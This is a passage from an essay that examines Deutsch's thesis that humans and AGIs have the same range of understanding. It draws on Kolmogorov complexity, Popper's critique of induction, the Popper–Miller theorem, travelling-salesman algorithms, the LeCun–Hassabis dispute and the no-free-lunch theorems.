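The clerk could do more than follow the rules, though. She could change an input and see what happened, label recurring patterns, and build a theory of what the alien was thinking, much as neuroscientists do with brains. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in an old mailing-list message. He wrote that a person without a visual cortex could comprehend a picture by M. C. Escher, "but only intellectually", by working through the constraints it sets up. In *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, he supposed that a human with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to reach "a distant causal comprehension"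 of some things that superhuman minds would invent with ease. He thought it was too early to tell whether anything would be totally incomprehensible.

Whether this distant comprehension is enough depends on what we want to understand. A blind person could prove that Escher's endless staircase is impossible, because nobody can climb at every step and end up at the height where they started. They would not know what the picture looks like, but they would know what is wrong with the staircase. In physics, people mostly want the second kind of knowledge, so Egan could be right about science even if some alien experiences remained inaccessible to us. But the clerk would have reached this understanding by guessing and testing, which is a different skill from following rules.

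### Universality without a mind

It takes surprisingly little to make a universal computer. Rule 110, for example, works on a row of cells, each black or white. A cell is black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all black. Otherwise it is white. If you start with a single black cell and write 1 for black and 0 for white, the first few rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101 and 11111.

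Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, conjectured in the 1980s that this rule is universal, and his assistant Matthew Cook later proved it. Cook showed how to write any program into the starting row, against a background pattern that repeats forever in both directions, so that the following rows carry out the program. The rule never changes, so the difference between a computation that proves theorems and one that does nothing useful must be in the starting row.

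Nobody thinks a row of cells understands quantum mechanics because it could run a physicist's program. Deutsch would agree, since he doesn't count his washing machine as a person even though it contains a universal computer. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains*, Wolfram writes that if the question of what bigger brains could do were about "computation in general", there wouldn't be much to discuss, because systems reach the same computational level at a low threshold. He is interested in how artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds in capability as they grew, and he asks what might happen well beyond the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. The hardware that runs these networks is universal whatever their size, so universality can't explain why the larger ones could do more.

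### The program we may not have

Another of Blackford's readers compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. On the same hardware, Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger, so Chessmaster would score about nine points in a hundred games against it. We can use a theorem about program length to think about such differences in software.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Yudkowsky uses this definition in a post called *Complexity and Intelligence*. The length depends on which machine runs the program, since something that is short to write for one machine may be long for another. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered in the 1960s that the choice of machine matters only up to a fixed amount. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that makes a universal machine U print the string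 x, and let K_V(x) be the same for another machine V. Then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c depends on U and V but not on x. This is the invariance theorem, and the proof is short. Because U is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like V. That program is an interpreter, and c is its length. To print x, give U the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x.

To run his iMac's software unmodified, Egan's Amiga would also need an interpreter, a program on one of the floppy disks that makes an Amiga imitate an iMac. Without it, no amount of disk swapping would let the Amiga run that software.

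Someone on Egan's side could welcome the theorem. Suppose an explanation takes a thousand bits in the alien's terms and the interpreter takes a trillion. The first explanation would take us a trillion and a thousand bits, but the next would take only another thousand. Learning a new subject is a bit like this, since the first textbook is hard and later papers get easier. But the theorem guarantees only that an interpreter exists, not that a person could find it or learn it so that it became part of how they think. A person who had it only on paper would be in the same position as the man in the Chinese room. The theorem is also about printing strings, so applying it to understanding is an analogy, as Egan's use of Turing-completeness was.

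The missing program need not be very long. Yudkowsky imagines someone spending a couple of months writing a 400-bit program that, with unlimited memory and time, would produce a whole universe containing a vast civilisation. By Kolmogorov's measure, the programmer's brain is more complex than the civilisation, because it takes more bits to specify one particular brain. The civilisation would still know far more mathematics. Yudkowsky thinks the programmer and the civilisation would be worth distinguishing even if the programmer could get answers by running the program and asking questions. The programmer need not be as smart as the civilisation, just as Einstein's mother need not have been a great physicist.

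The same example makes it hard to argue from program length that people are limited. If 400 bits can grow into a civilisation that knows more than any of us, a mind that starts with a small program could also learn far more than that program seems to contain. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a self-improving AI doesn't have to increase its Kolmogorov complexity to get better at solving problems.

### Explanation as a further property

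Deutsch's defenders can accept all of this and say that explanatory universality is a further property, which people have and chimpanzees, washing machines and Rule 110 don't. On their view, Turing-completeness only rules out the possibility that a brain is physically unable to run the right thoughts, and people can understand anything because they can also guess at explanations and criticise their guesses. So the person with the notebook, unlike Searle's clerk, would be trying to work out what problem the alien was solving and why each step helped.

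This answers the chimpanzee objection, but Turing's theorem then no longer supports the conclusion. Computer scientists can prove that a universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, and separately invented definitions of computation, such as Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, turned out to be equivalent. There is no such proof for explanation, and if Deutsch is right that it can't be defined, we can't check whether two definitions of it are equivalent either.

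The remaining support comes from what people have understood so far. Vinding points out that we can already say true things about any possible future intelligence. Its resources would be finite, however large, so patterns of information inside it would compete for them, and he expects evolution, parasites and symbiosis among those patterns. Chimpanzees can't say anything comparable about human politics or science. This is good evidence of a big difference between chimpanzees and us, but weaker evidence that we could understand what such a mind was thinking about, because these descriptions are very general. I can know that a pharmaceutical company has a limited budget and competing departments without knowing any chemistry.

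The reader who compared the chess programs also thought that Einstein could explain all his ideas to us, and that an alien only moderately smarter than Einstein could explain to him everything it knew. If each mind can teach the one just below it, even a very distant mind's ideas could reach us in stages. But the reader added that Einstein's explanations only reached those of us who aren't too stupid, "which is sort of the point". Few physicists followed special relativity in 1905, and students now learn it in their first year at university, so good teaching can bring an idea to many more people. Most people still never learn it, and nobody knows how many could if they had years to spend, a good tutor and a reason to care. If some people never could, then humans already show that a mind can explain some things without being able to understand everything.

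## Is conjecture and criticism the only way to create knowledge?

If every possible mind has to learn by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, a superintelligence would have no method that people lack, and could outdo us only by guessing and criticising better or faster. Deutsch takes this view of knowledge from Popper, who spent much of his career arguing against its main competitor, induction.

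### Popper's case against induction

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to a general rule. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, uses swans to illustrate the problem. If all swans are white, then every swan seen in Austria in 1796 was white. The reverse doesn't follow, because there could be a black swan somewhere else.

Popper concluded that no amount of observation can establish a general law, and that science doesn't need it to. A scientist starts with a problem, guesses at a law, works out what the law forbids, and looks for that. One black swan refutes "all swans are white" by ordinary deduction. Popper calls a law that survives severe tests corroborated, but he doesn't mean that it has become probable. He also denied that guesses come out of the data. When he opened a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to observe carefully and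 write down what they had observed, they asked what he wanted them to observe.

Many people who accept that observation can't prove a law still think it can make the law more probable. If a law G implies the evidence E, then p(G | E) = p(G) / p(E). Since p(E) is less than one, the evidence raises the probability of the law. One of Popper's answers was that a law covering infinitely many cases starts with a probability of zero, and, as *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) explains, no evidence can change a probability of zero. If each swan has a 99 percent chance of being white, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand swans are all white is about 1 in 23,000, and it shrinks toward zero as the number grows. But anyone who suspects that swans share a cause of their colour has no reason to assume they are independent. *Problems with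 Popper* (2012) argues that Popper's grasp of elementary probability wasn't good enough to test a possibly biased coin.

Masrani presents a better argument from Popper. The laws "all swans are white" and "all swans are violet, except in Austria, where they are white" both imply that Austrian swans are white, so seeing white swans in Austria multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. Someone who starts out thinking the first law is a thousand times more likely than the second will still think so, however many of these swans they see. Masrani concludes that probabilistic induction is impossible.

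A Bayesian, who treats learning as the revision of probabilities, can accept this arithmetic. Evidence that two laws predict equally well can't separate them, so a preference for one has to come from the initial probabilities or from observing swans in Denmark. But Popper's method has the same difficulty, since Austrian swans refute neither law. Deutsch would reject the law with violet swans as easy to vary, because nothing explains why the border matters and Portugal could replace Denmark. Both approaches therefore need something besides the existing data to choose between the laws. Masrani's argument applies only to laws that imply their evidence outright. The law that half of any sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years gives only a probability for each count of decays, so the counts can favour it over a rival.

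Popper saw a similar process of trial and error throughout biology, and often said that the difference between an amoeba and Einstein is that Einstein can let his theories die in his place. Deutsch makes this a general account of knowledge. In evolution, mutations take the place of guesses and natural selection takes the place of criticism, and Deutsch counts the resulting adaptations as knowledge. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in the podcast episode *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that someone who didn't know the Earth had an atmosphere might infer it from the genome of a bat. Such knowledge concerns only the bat's surroundings, whereas people have explanations of quasars. But Deutsch still counts it as knowledge, even if nobody understands it.

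### The Popper–Miller theorem

In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller published a two-page argument that evidence never gives inductive support at all. Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, remark that such proofs have been falling "dead-born from the Press" since Hume, and that this one strikes them as pretty. They measure the support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h by the change in its probability:

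s(h, e) = p(h | e) − p(h)

*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) uses the example of a coin that may have two heads. If the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, there are three possibilities before a flip: two-headed and heads (probability 1/2), fair and heads (1/4), and fair and tails (1/4). A flip that lands heads rules out the last, so the probability that the coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

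Popper and Miller split a hypothesis h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not e", where e is the evidence. Together the two statements imply h, and the support for h is always the sum of the support for each.

| Statement | Before the flip | After heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has two heads (h) | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| It has two heads, or this flip lands heads (h or e) | 3/4 | 1 | +1/4 |
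| It has two heads, or this flip lands tails (h or not e) | 3/4 | 2/3 | −1/12 |

"h or e" becomes certain because it follows from e. "h or not e" loses probability because the flip ruled out one of the ways it could have been true. In general, e's support for it is −(1 − p(e))(1 − p(h | e)), which is never positive, whatever the starting probabilities. Popper and Miller regard "h or not e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and conclude that evidence always counts against that part.

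Deutsch told Carroll that he and Matjaž Leonardis had been writing a paper about the theorem for years. He takes it to show that evidence can raise our credence (degree of belief) in a theory while lowering it for most of the theory's consequences. He illustrates this with Linda, a character from a psychology experiment. Evidence that she works in a bank supports the theory "Linda is a banker and a feminist", but given the stereotypes in the story, it counts against one of the theory's consequences, that she is a feminist.

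Carroll wasn't convinced by this, because the same evidence also supports "Linda is a banker and not a feminist". Suppose that of a hundred women like Linda, ten are feminist bankers, thirty are other bankers, forty are feminists with other jobs and twenty are neither. Learning that she is a banker raises the probability of "banker and feminist" from 10 to 25 percent and lowers that of "feminist" from 50 to 25 percent. A Bayesian would calculate the probability of "feminist" directly, not infer that it rose because the probability of "banker and feminist" did. The final probabilities are consistent, since "feminist" is no less probable than "banker and feminist". Deutsch's example shows that evidence can make a theory more probable without making all its consequences more probable, but Bayesian reasoning doesn't require that it do so.

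Critics of the theorem usually dispute the claim that "h or not e" is all of h that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that many consequences of h follow only from both statements together. For the coin, one of them is "the next flip will land heads", which goes beyond what anyone has seen but still rises in probability from 3/4 to 5/6. Popper and Miller answered that critics had found no positive support without some logical overlap between evidence and hypothesis, and challenged them to define the excess content better. They could also split the prediction about the next flip in the same way, and one piece would again lose probability. But the gambler still has better reason to bet on heads than before, which is the kind of learning from experience that defenders of induction wanted.

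Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, questions whether the support for "h or e" is purely deductive. He gives two cases with the same logical relations, and in both the evidence lowers the probability of "h or not e" by 0.2. In one case it raises the probability of "h or e" by 0.3, so it supports the hypothesis overall, and in the other the increase is only 0.1, so it counts against the hypothesis. Deduction can't explain the difference, because e implies "h or e" in both cases and implication doesn't come in degrees. The theorem is correct, but these replies show that it doesn't make learning from evidence impossible. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes a non-Bayesian method in which "h or not e" can gain support for some hypotheses.

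Deutsch has other objections to Bayesianism that don't depend on the theorem. His *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* points out that "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" explains something and "the sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing. If the first has an amount q of whatever science tries to maximise, the second has none. If that quantity were a probability, the second would have 1 − q. Quantum theory and relativity also contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, though knowing both is far better than knowing neither. A Bayesian can reply that scientists want theories to be informative as well as probable, and that one can consistently believe each theory is nearly right where physicists have tested it. Deutsch's complaint that this leaves out how anybody thinks of a theory in the first place is stronger.

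### Three rivals

Bayesian updating starts from a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, and changes the probabilities as evidence arrives. A Popperian can call the list a set of conjectures and the changes a form of criticism that comes in degrees, with refutation as the extreme case, where the evidence had zero probability under a hypothesis. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Ten heads in a row don't refute the hypothesis that it is fair, but they lower its probability from 1/2 to 1/1025. But updating never adds to the list. If a magnet under the table is causing the heads and nobody thought of magnets, more flips won't add that hypothesis. Deutsch made much the same complaint to Carroll, saying that Bayesians picture all the propositions as available from the start, while scientists have at most a handful of good explanations.

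Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by taking as its hypotheses all the computer programs that could print the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so if the violet-swan law takes ten more bits to write than the white-swan law, it starts with 1/1024 of the white-swan law's weight. Observations eliminate every program whose output doesn't match, and the method predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

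Solomonoff's method looks very much like conjecture and refutation, except that nobody guesses anything and the only criticism is a mismatch with the data. No computer can carry it out exactly, because Turing proved that no machine can always tell which programs will stop, but a computer can get closer with more time. The universal explainer argument also allows people unlimited time, so slowness alone is not a reason to reject Solomonoff's method. Deutsch could fairly reply that a weighted vote among programs gives predictions and not explanations, though some of those programs might contain what he would call an explanation.

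Today's language models are trained by gradient descent. Suppose a program predicts y by multiplying x by an adjustable number w, which starts at 1, and the training example is x = 2, y = 6. The program predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The slope of the squared error shows that increasing w would reduce the error, so the training procedure raises w a little, say to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6. The next step raises w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A language model has billions of such numbers, and training adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next word of a text.

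A Popperian can call each setting of the numbers in gradient descent a conjecture and each error a criticism, but the error also determines which setting to try next. The data are therefore used to choose the guesses as well as to test them. Popper thought of guesses as free inventions that are then tested against the world, and mutations are likewise blind to what the animal needs. In the small example, one could say the real conjecture was the programmer's choice of the formula y = wx, but language models learn French grammar without their designers putting it in. Deutsch counts what evolution puts into genes as knowledge, so it is hard to see why he wouldn't count what these models learn.

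Deutsch reminded Carroll that for Popper the content of a theory lies in what it rules out. If a conjecture is any candidate and criticism is anything that removes or adjusts candidates, the thesis that knowledge comes only from conjecture and criticism rules out only a learner that gets general laws from data while contributing nothing of its own. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't limit how much minds can differ. If criticism has to mean arguing about whether an explanation is good, the thesis rules out much more, including evolution as a source of knowledge, so Deutsch has to restrict it to explanatory knowledge. The evidence for this restricted version is that people have produced every explanation we know of, but people are only one kind of mind.

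### The same method with better guesses

Even if every mind that explains anything does it by conjecture and criticism, minds could still differ enormously in how good their guesses are. Suppose two minds each test one guess a minute, and the chance that a guess is the right idea is one in a thousand for the first mind and one in a billion for the second. The first mind would take about 17 hours on average to find the idea, and the second about 1,900 years. After forty years without a break, the second mind would have about a 2 percent chance of having found it. If a problem needed ten such ideas in a row, the average times would be about a week and about 19,000 years.

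Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, thinks about intelligence in a similar way. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, he describes it as hitting tiny, valuable targets in exponentially large search spaces. By the definitions used earlier, the gap between the two minds is only one of degree, because the slower one eventually hits the target too. A million people with the worse odds, each trying something different, would together take about as long as the better mind alone.

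Minds can also differ in their criticism. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* describes how ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift during the year. They do appear to shift, but so slightly that nobody measured it until 1838. The Athenians' argument was sensible, but someone who took seriously the possibility that the stars are extremely far away would have kept considering the idea.

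Deutsch can say that guessing well is a skill people acquire. A chess master doesn't consider most of the moves that tempt a beginner, but we don't conclude that the master has a different kind of mind, and the master can teach. But the thesis that all knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism doesn't guarantee that teaching would close every such gap, or that a person has any chance of guessing every idea. A person could produce the text of any explanation by flipping coins, but a thousand-bit text would take about 10^301 attempts on average, and the person would still have to recognise it as right. So even if all minds create knowledge by the same method, they could still differ in kind, unless Deutsch's separate claim that people can reach any idea is also true.

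### What Deutsch says about language models

Deutsch doesn't expect anyone to reach AGI by making language models bigger. He told Carroll that AGI requires a new theory of creativity, which would be mostly philosophy. He thinks people differ from the great apes by only a few kilobytes of code, so he expects an AGI program to be short and doesn't think trillions more bits of data would supply it. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of one of his talks, states his view that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

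His followers put this more strongly. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the hope that minds will emerge from larger models to the old belief in spontaneous generation. It argues that scaling improves pattern recognition but will never create explanatory universality. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, similarly argues that models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof but lack a mechanism for inventing explanatory hypotheses. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed when there were few observations to find patterns in. This is a good objection to the idea that creativity is just data compression, but it is less clear that it applies to a model trained on everything physicists had written by 1915, including their arguments and unsolved problems as well as their measurements.

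In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch what would change his mind, and suggested a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which retells a Business Insider report, and The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* both report his answer.

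The story matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and less about turning them into actions. Language models already come up with some good guesses. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old math problem, and that mathematicians then verified the result. An amateur, Liam Price, gave it the problem, so the model would fail the part of the test about choosing one. Some people would do badly on the other part. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams, which doesn't tell us much about how he found them.

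If GPT-8 passed the test after the same sort of training as today's models, Deutsch would have to give up his view that nobody can build AGI without first having a theory of creativity. He could still hold that AGIs and humans have the same range. That view would fit well with physicists learning a theory of quantum gravity from GPT-8.

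## Ability in principle and ability within limited time and memory

Deutsch's claim that AGIs and humans have the same range is about what each could eventually understand. People who worry about superintelligence usually have in mind what it could do in a week or a year. A mind M's ability in principle, A(M), is the set of problems it could solve with unlimited time, storage and patience. Its resource-bounded competence, C(M, t, s), is the set of problems it can solve within time t and storage s. Both definitions use problems because solutions are easier to count than insights, though someone might solve a problem without understanding it, like the man in the Chinese room.

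Every problem in A(M) is also in C(M, t, s) for some finite t and s. So if two minds have the same ability in principle, each can eventually solve whatever the other solves in an hour, but it might take two hours, or it might take longer than the universe has existed.

### Doing a computer's work by hand

Suppose a computer performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one high-end AI chip on low-precision arithmetic, and a person simulates it with pencil and paper at one operation every ten seconds. One second of the computer's work takes her 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. If she had started at the Big Bang, she would now be simulating the computer's 44th second. At one operation per line and fifty lines per sheet, the record of a single second would make a stack of paper about two million kilometres high, five times the distance to the Moon.

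If all eight billion people on Earth worked without sleep and divided the work evenly, they could do one second of the machine's computation in about two weeks. But many calculations don't divide like that, because each step needs the result of the one before.

The person still has the same ability in principle as the computer. Deutsch would say she should use the same technology to speed up her own thinking, which would close the gap once somebody had worked out how to do it. The gap would last until then, and we can't predict from the theory of computation how long that would be.

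### A better method

How much a mind gets done depends on more than its speed and memory. Suppose a traveller wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. From a fixed starting point, she can visit the other 19 in 19! orders. Each trip has the same length in reverse, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, trips to compare. A computer that checked a billion trips every second would take almost two years.

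Michael Held and Richard Karp, and independently Richard Bellman, published a better method in 1962. Suppose the traveller started at A and has reached D by way of B and C. She has the same cities left to visit whether she went A–B–C–D or A–C–B–D, so she can forget the longer of the two routes. For every group of cities, and each city in it where a route could end, the method records the length of the shortest route from the start through the whole group to that city. It uses the results for groups of one city to work out groups of two, then three, and so on up to all 19, and then adds the journey home. Ten given cities can be visited in 9! = 362,880 orders if the last one is fixed, and the method keeps a single number for all of them.

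For n cities this takes about n² × 2^n steps. With 20 cities that is about 4 × 10^8, so the same computer would finish in under half a second. Someone who checked every trip would need hardware about 145 million times faster to finish as quickly. With 30 cities, they would need hardware about 5 × 10^18 times faster.

For 20 cities, the method needs a table of about five million lengths, while someone checking every trip has to remember only the best one so far. A fast thinker with nowhere to write would have to check every trip. By hand, at one step every ten seconds, the table method would take about 130 years, and checking every trip would take about 19 billion years.

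Deutsch's claim that minds differ only in speed and memory was about hardware, so he can accept that they also differ in method. He considers a method to be software, which people can acquire. He told Patel that his colleague Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Hall's hardware doesn't prevent him. The travelling salesman example supports Deutsch here, since a paragraph was enough to explain the main idea of the Held–Karp method, and a lead of 145 million to one can disappear in an afternoon if whoever is ahead explains their method.

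But someone has to find the method first. Mathematicians had known about the problem for about thirty years before 1962. A mind that found such methods in a day would always be ahead of everyone it hadn't taught, and it might find more methods while teaching them. Some methods might also be too long for anyone to learn in a lifetime, but even then the gap would be one of degree.

### How large can a gap in degree get?

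Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that enormous differences in computing time are qualitative as well as quantitative. Philosophers often treat whether something is computable as a deep question and how long it takes as an engineering one. Aaronson thinks this would be reasonable if the choice were between 10 seconds and 20 seconds, but not if it were between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds. He compares the larger gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

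Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, such as 2^n. For n = 20, n² is 400 and 2^n is about a million. For n = 100, they are 10,000 and about 10^30. Aaronson treats the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth as a middle ground between finer and coarser ones. Finer distinctions, such as n steps against 2n, depend too much on the details of the machine to tell us much. The distinction between finite and infinite doesn't depend on those details, but it leaves out differences that matter, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it.

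The distinction between degree and kind used here is based on the difference between finite and infinite, so a mind that takes twice as long as another and one that would need longer than the life of the universe both count as differing only in degree. By that standard, anyone who can check proofs is as good at finding short ones as the best mathematician, because they could check every possible string of symbols.

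Aaronson suggests that ordinary knowledge often includes a time limit. Knowing Spanish means having an internal procedure for answering a very large set of questions, and he would add that the procedure has to work in a reasonable time. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few could quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although both answers express the same fact. If understanding also includes a time limit, someone who could follow an alien's theory only after ten billion years wouldn't understand it in the usual sense. Deutsch could accept this use of "understand" and still say that nothing in the theory is beyond their ability in principle.

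Doing something within limited time and memory may also be part of what makes it understanding. Suppose two people never need to exchange more than 10^20 bits before one of them is convinced that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply at each point, and a computer that only looked up replies could pass for a person. The table is far too big to fit in the observable universe, but that doesn't matter for ability in principle. Some of Searle's critics say that such a table would understand nothing, whereas a compact program that gave the same replies would need concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

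Explanations save time and memory. One example is the question of whether 21 pigeons can fit into 20 holes with no two sharing. There are about 2 × 10^27 ways to assign the pigeons, and Aaronson describes software that worked through possibilities like these without using the general reason that none could succeed. A person who notices that there are more pigeons than holes can answer immediately. Deutsch could cite this example, because people found the answer by explanation when much faster machines didn't. But it illustrates equally well how we might look beside a mind with better explanations than ours.

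There are probably limits on how much better a method can get. The travelling salesman problem is one of the NP-complete problems, and an efficient method for any of them would give an efficient method for all. Nearly all experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either. With unlimited storage and 10^15 steps a second, the Held–Karp method would take about 48 days for 60 cities and about 245,000 years for 80. Programs that exploit the features of particular maps have found the shortest trip through tens of thousands of points, but no known method is fast on every map. A superintelligence could still be much better than us at solving the maps that come up in practice.

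### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly, one talking mostly about competence and the other mostly about ability in principle. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said "We suck" at chess because we lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

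Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general system can, in the Turing machine sense, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

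LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

Hassabis's claim about Turing machines concerns A(M) and LeCun's reply concerns C(M, t, s), so both could be right. Hassabis's remark about chess is more interesting because people invented chess, and then aeroplanes, in a limited time with the brains they had, which is evidence about competence. It is also another case of something that evolved for one use working for others.

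LeCun's point about functions comes from counting. Take a function that answers yes or no to each pattern of on/off inputs. Two inputs have four patterns, so there are 2^4 = 16 functions. Fifty inputs have about 10^15 patterns, so there are about 2^(10^15) functions. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections could store ten bits, the brain would hold 10^15 bits, about enough to tell those functions apart. A 51st input squares the number of functions, and the brain could then represent only a tiny share of them. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so for functions of its signals the share would be far smaller still.

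The same arithmetic applies to any machine. One with a million times the brain's memory would run out of space at about 70 inputs instead of 50. A superintelligence could therefore also represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, so LeCun's point gives no reason to expect that it would stand to us as we stand to apes. Almost all of these functions are long, patternless lists of yes and no, and being unable to memorise one is no great failure of understanding.

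LeCun and three co-authors developed his view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They argue that evolution made people very good at learning what they needed to survive and poor at learning much else. They say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, and that many animals can do things people can't do well, such as echolocation. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and argue that even if they are, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think our intelligence seems general to us because we can't see our blind spots.

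The chess example is about competence, because chess is a finite game and people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Echolocation isn't much of a blind spot either, since people have built sonar, and some blind people find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. A blind spot would count against Deutsch only if people couldn't make up for it with any amount of time or any tool, and Goldfeder and his colleagues don't give an example of one like that.

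They propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns, which is a demanding measure of competence. A system that learned in a day what takes a person ten years would learn about 3,650 times as fast, even if the person could learn everything it could.

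Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that one system will be best at everything. A system with limited capacity that has to fold laundry as well as proteins will probably fold proteins less well than a specialist, unless it contains specialised parts. If so, a mind that outperforms us in nearly every field might be a collection of specialists, but that would make little difference to us.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

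Both Hassabis and the 2026 paper appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a light is either red or green each day, and all 16 possible four-day sequences are equally likely. After three green days, two sequences remain, one ending in green and the other in red, so a learner who predicts green is as likely to be right as one who predicts red. The same is true whatever the first three days were, so every way of predicting the fourth day is right in exactly half of the 16 cases.

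David Wolpert proved the first of these theorems in the 1990s. In general, all algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that no program that learns to sort things into categories does better than random guessing on new cases, averaged over every possible situation.

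The result depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely, so it doesn't show that nothing can be a better learner than anything else. Wolpert stresses that the theorems aren't an argument for this assumption, which he uses as a tool for proving other things. In the example with the light, the assumption means that we can't infer anything about the fourth day from three green days. If the world were like that, nobody could learn anything from experience, and a superintelligence would predict no better than chance.

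Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes exactly when the result holds for search, where the aim is to find the best value of a function. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally on average if and only if shuffling the values of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. Maps of real mountain ranges don't form such a set, because shuffling the heights of the squares on a map gives a jumble of peaks next to pits that no real range looks like. So a climber who keeps walking uphill will usually find high ground faster than someone who tries squares at random. Igel and Toussaint think the problems that matter in practice are also unlikely to form such a set.

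Real data are also much more regular than data chosen at random. Fewer than one in a million strings of a thousand binary digits can be shortened by more than 20 digits, whatever compression method we use. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible and that modern neural networks also favour simple patterns. Even networks designed for images have preferences that help with tables of quite different data. A single, fairly general learner can therefore do well on many real-world problems.

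Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem still supports a claim close to Popper's view of observation, that a learner has to bring some assumption of its own to the data. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that Wolpert's claim covers only algorithms that work from data alone. The theorem doesn't prevent one learner from beating another at every task that anyone cares about. Goldfeder and colleagues argue separately that a system with finite energy has less to use on each task if it attempts more of them. That is true for a fixed amount of energy, but a system with a thousand times as much energy as a specialist could attempt a hundred tasks and still use ten times as much on each as the specialist uses on its one task.

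### Do people differ only in software?

People are the only explainers we know of, and they differ widely in what they manage to understand. Patel asked Deutsch whether someone of very low ability could devise the theory of quantum computing if they wanted to. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, which put 21 to 24 percent of Americans at its lowest level, and said that these people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they can't explain quantum computing, he asked, doesn't the theory of universal explainers fail?

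Patel's description is harsher than the findings of the 1992 survey. Many people at its lowest level could add up a deposit slip, and about a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English. The latest official figures, from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, put 28 percent of American adults at Level 1 or below in literacy in 2023, up from 19 percent in 2017. The 1992 survey used different levels, so its figures can't be compared directly with these. But a rise of nine points in six years is far too fast to come from a change in people's genes. Some of it may come from changes in the test and in who took it, and the rest has to come from education, migration or how people spend their time.

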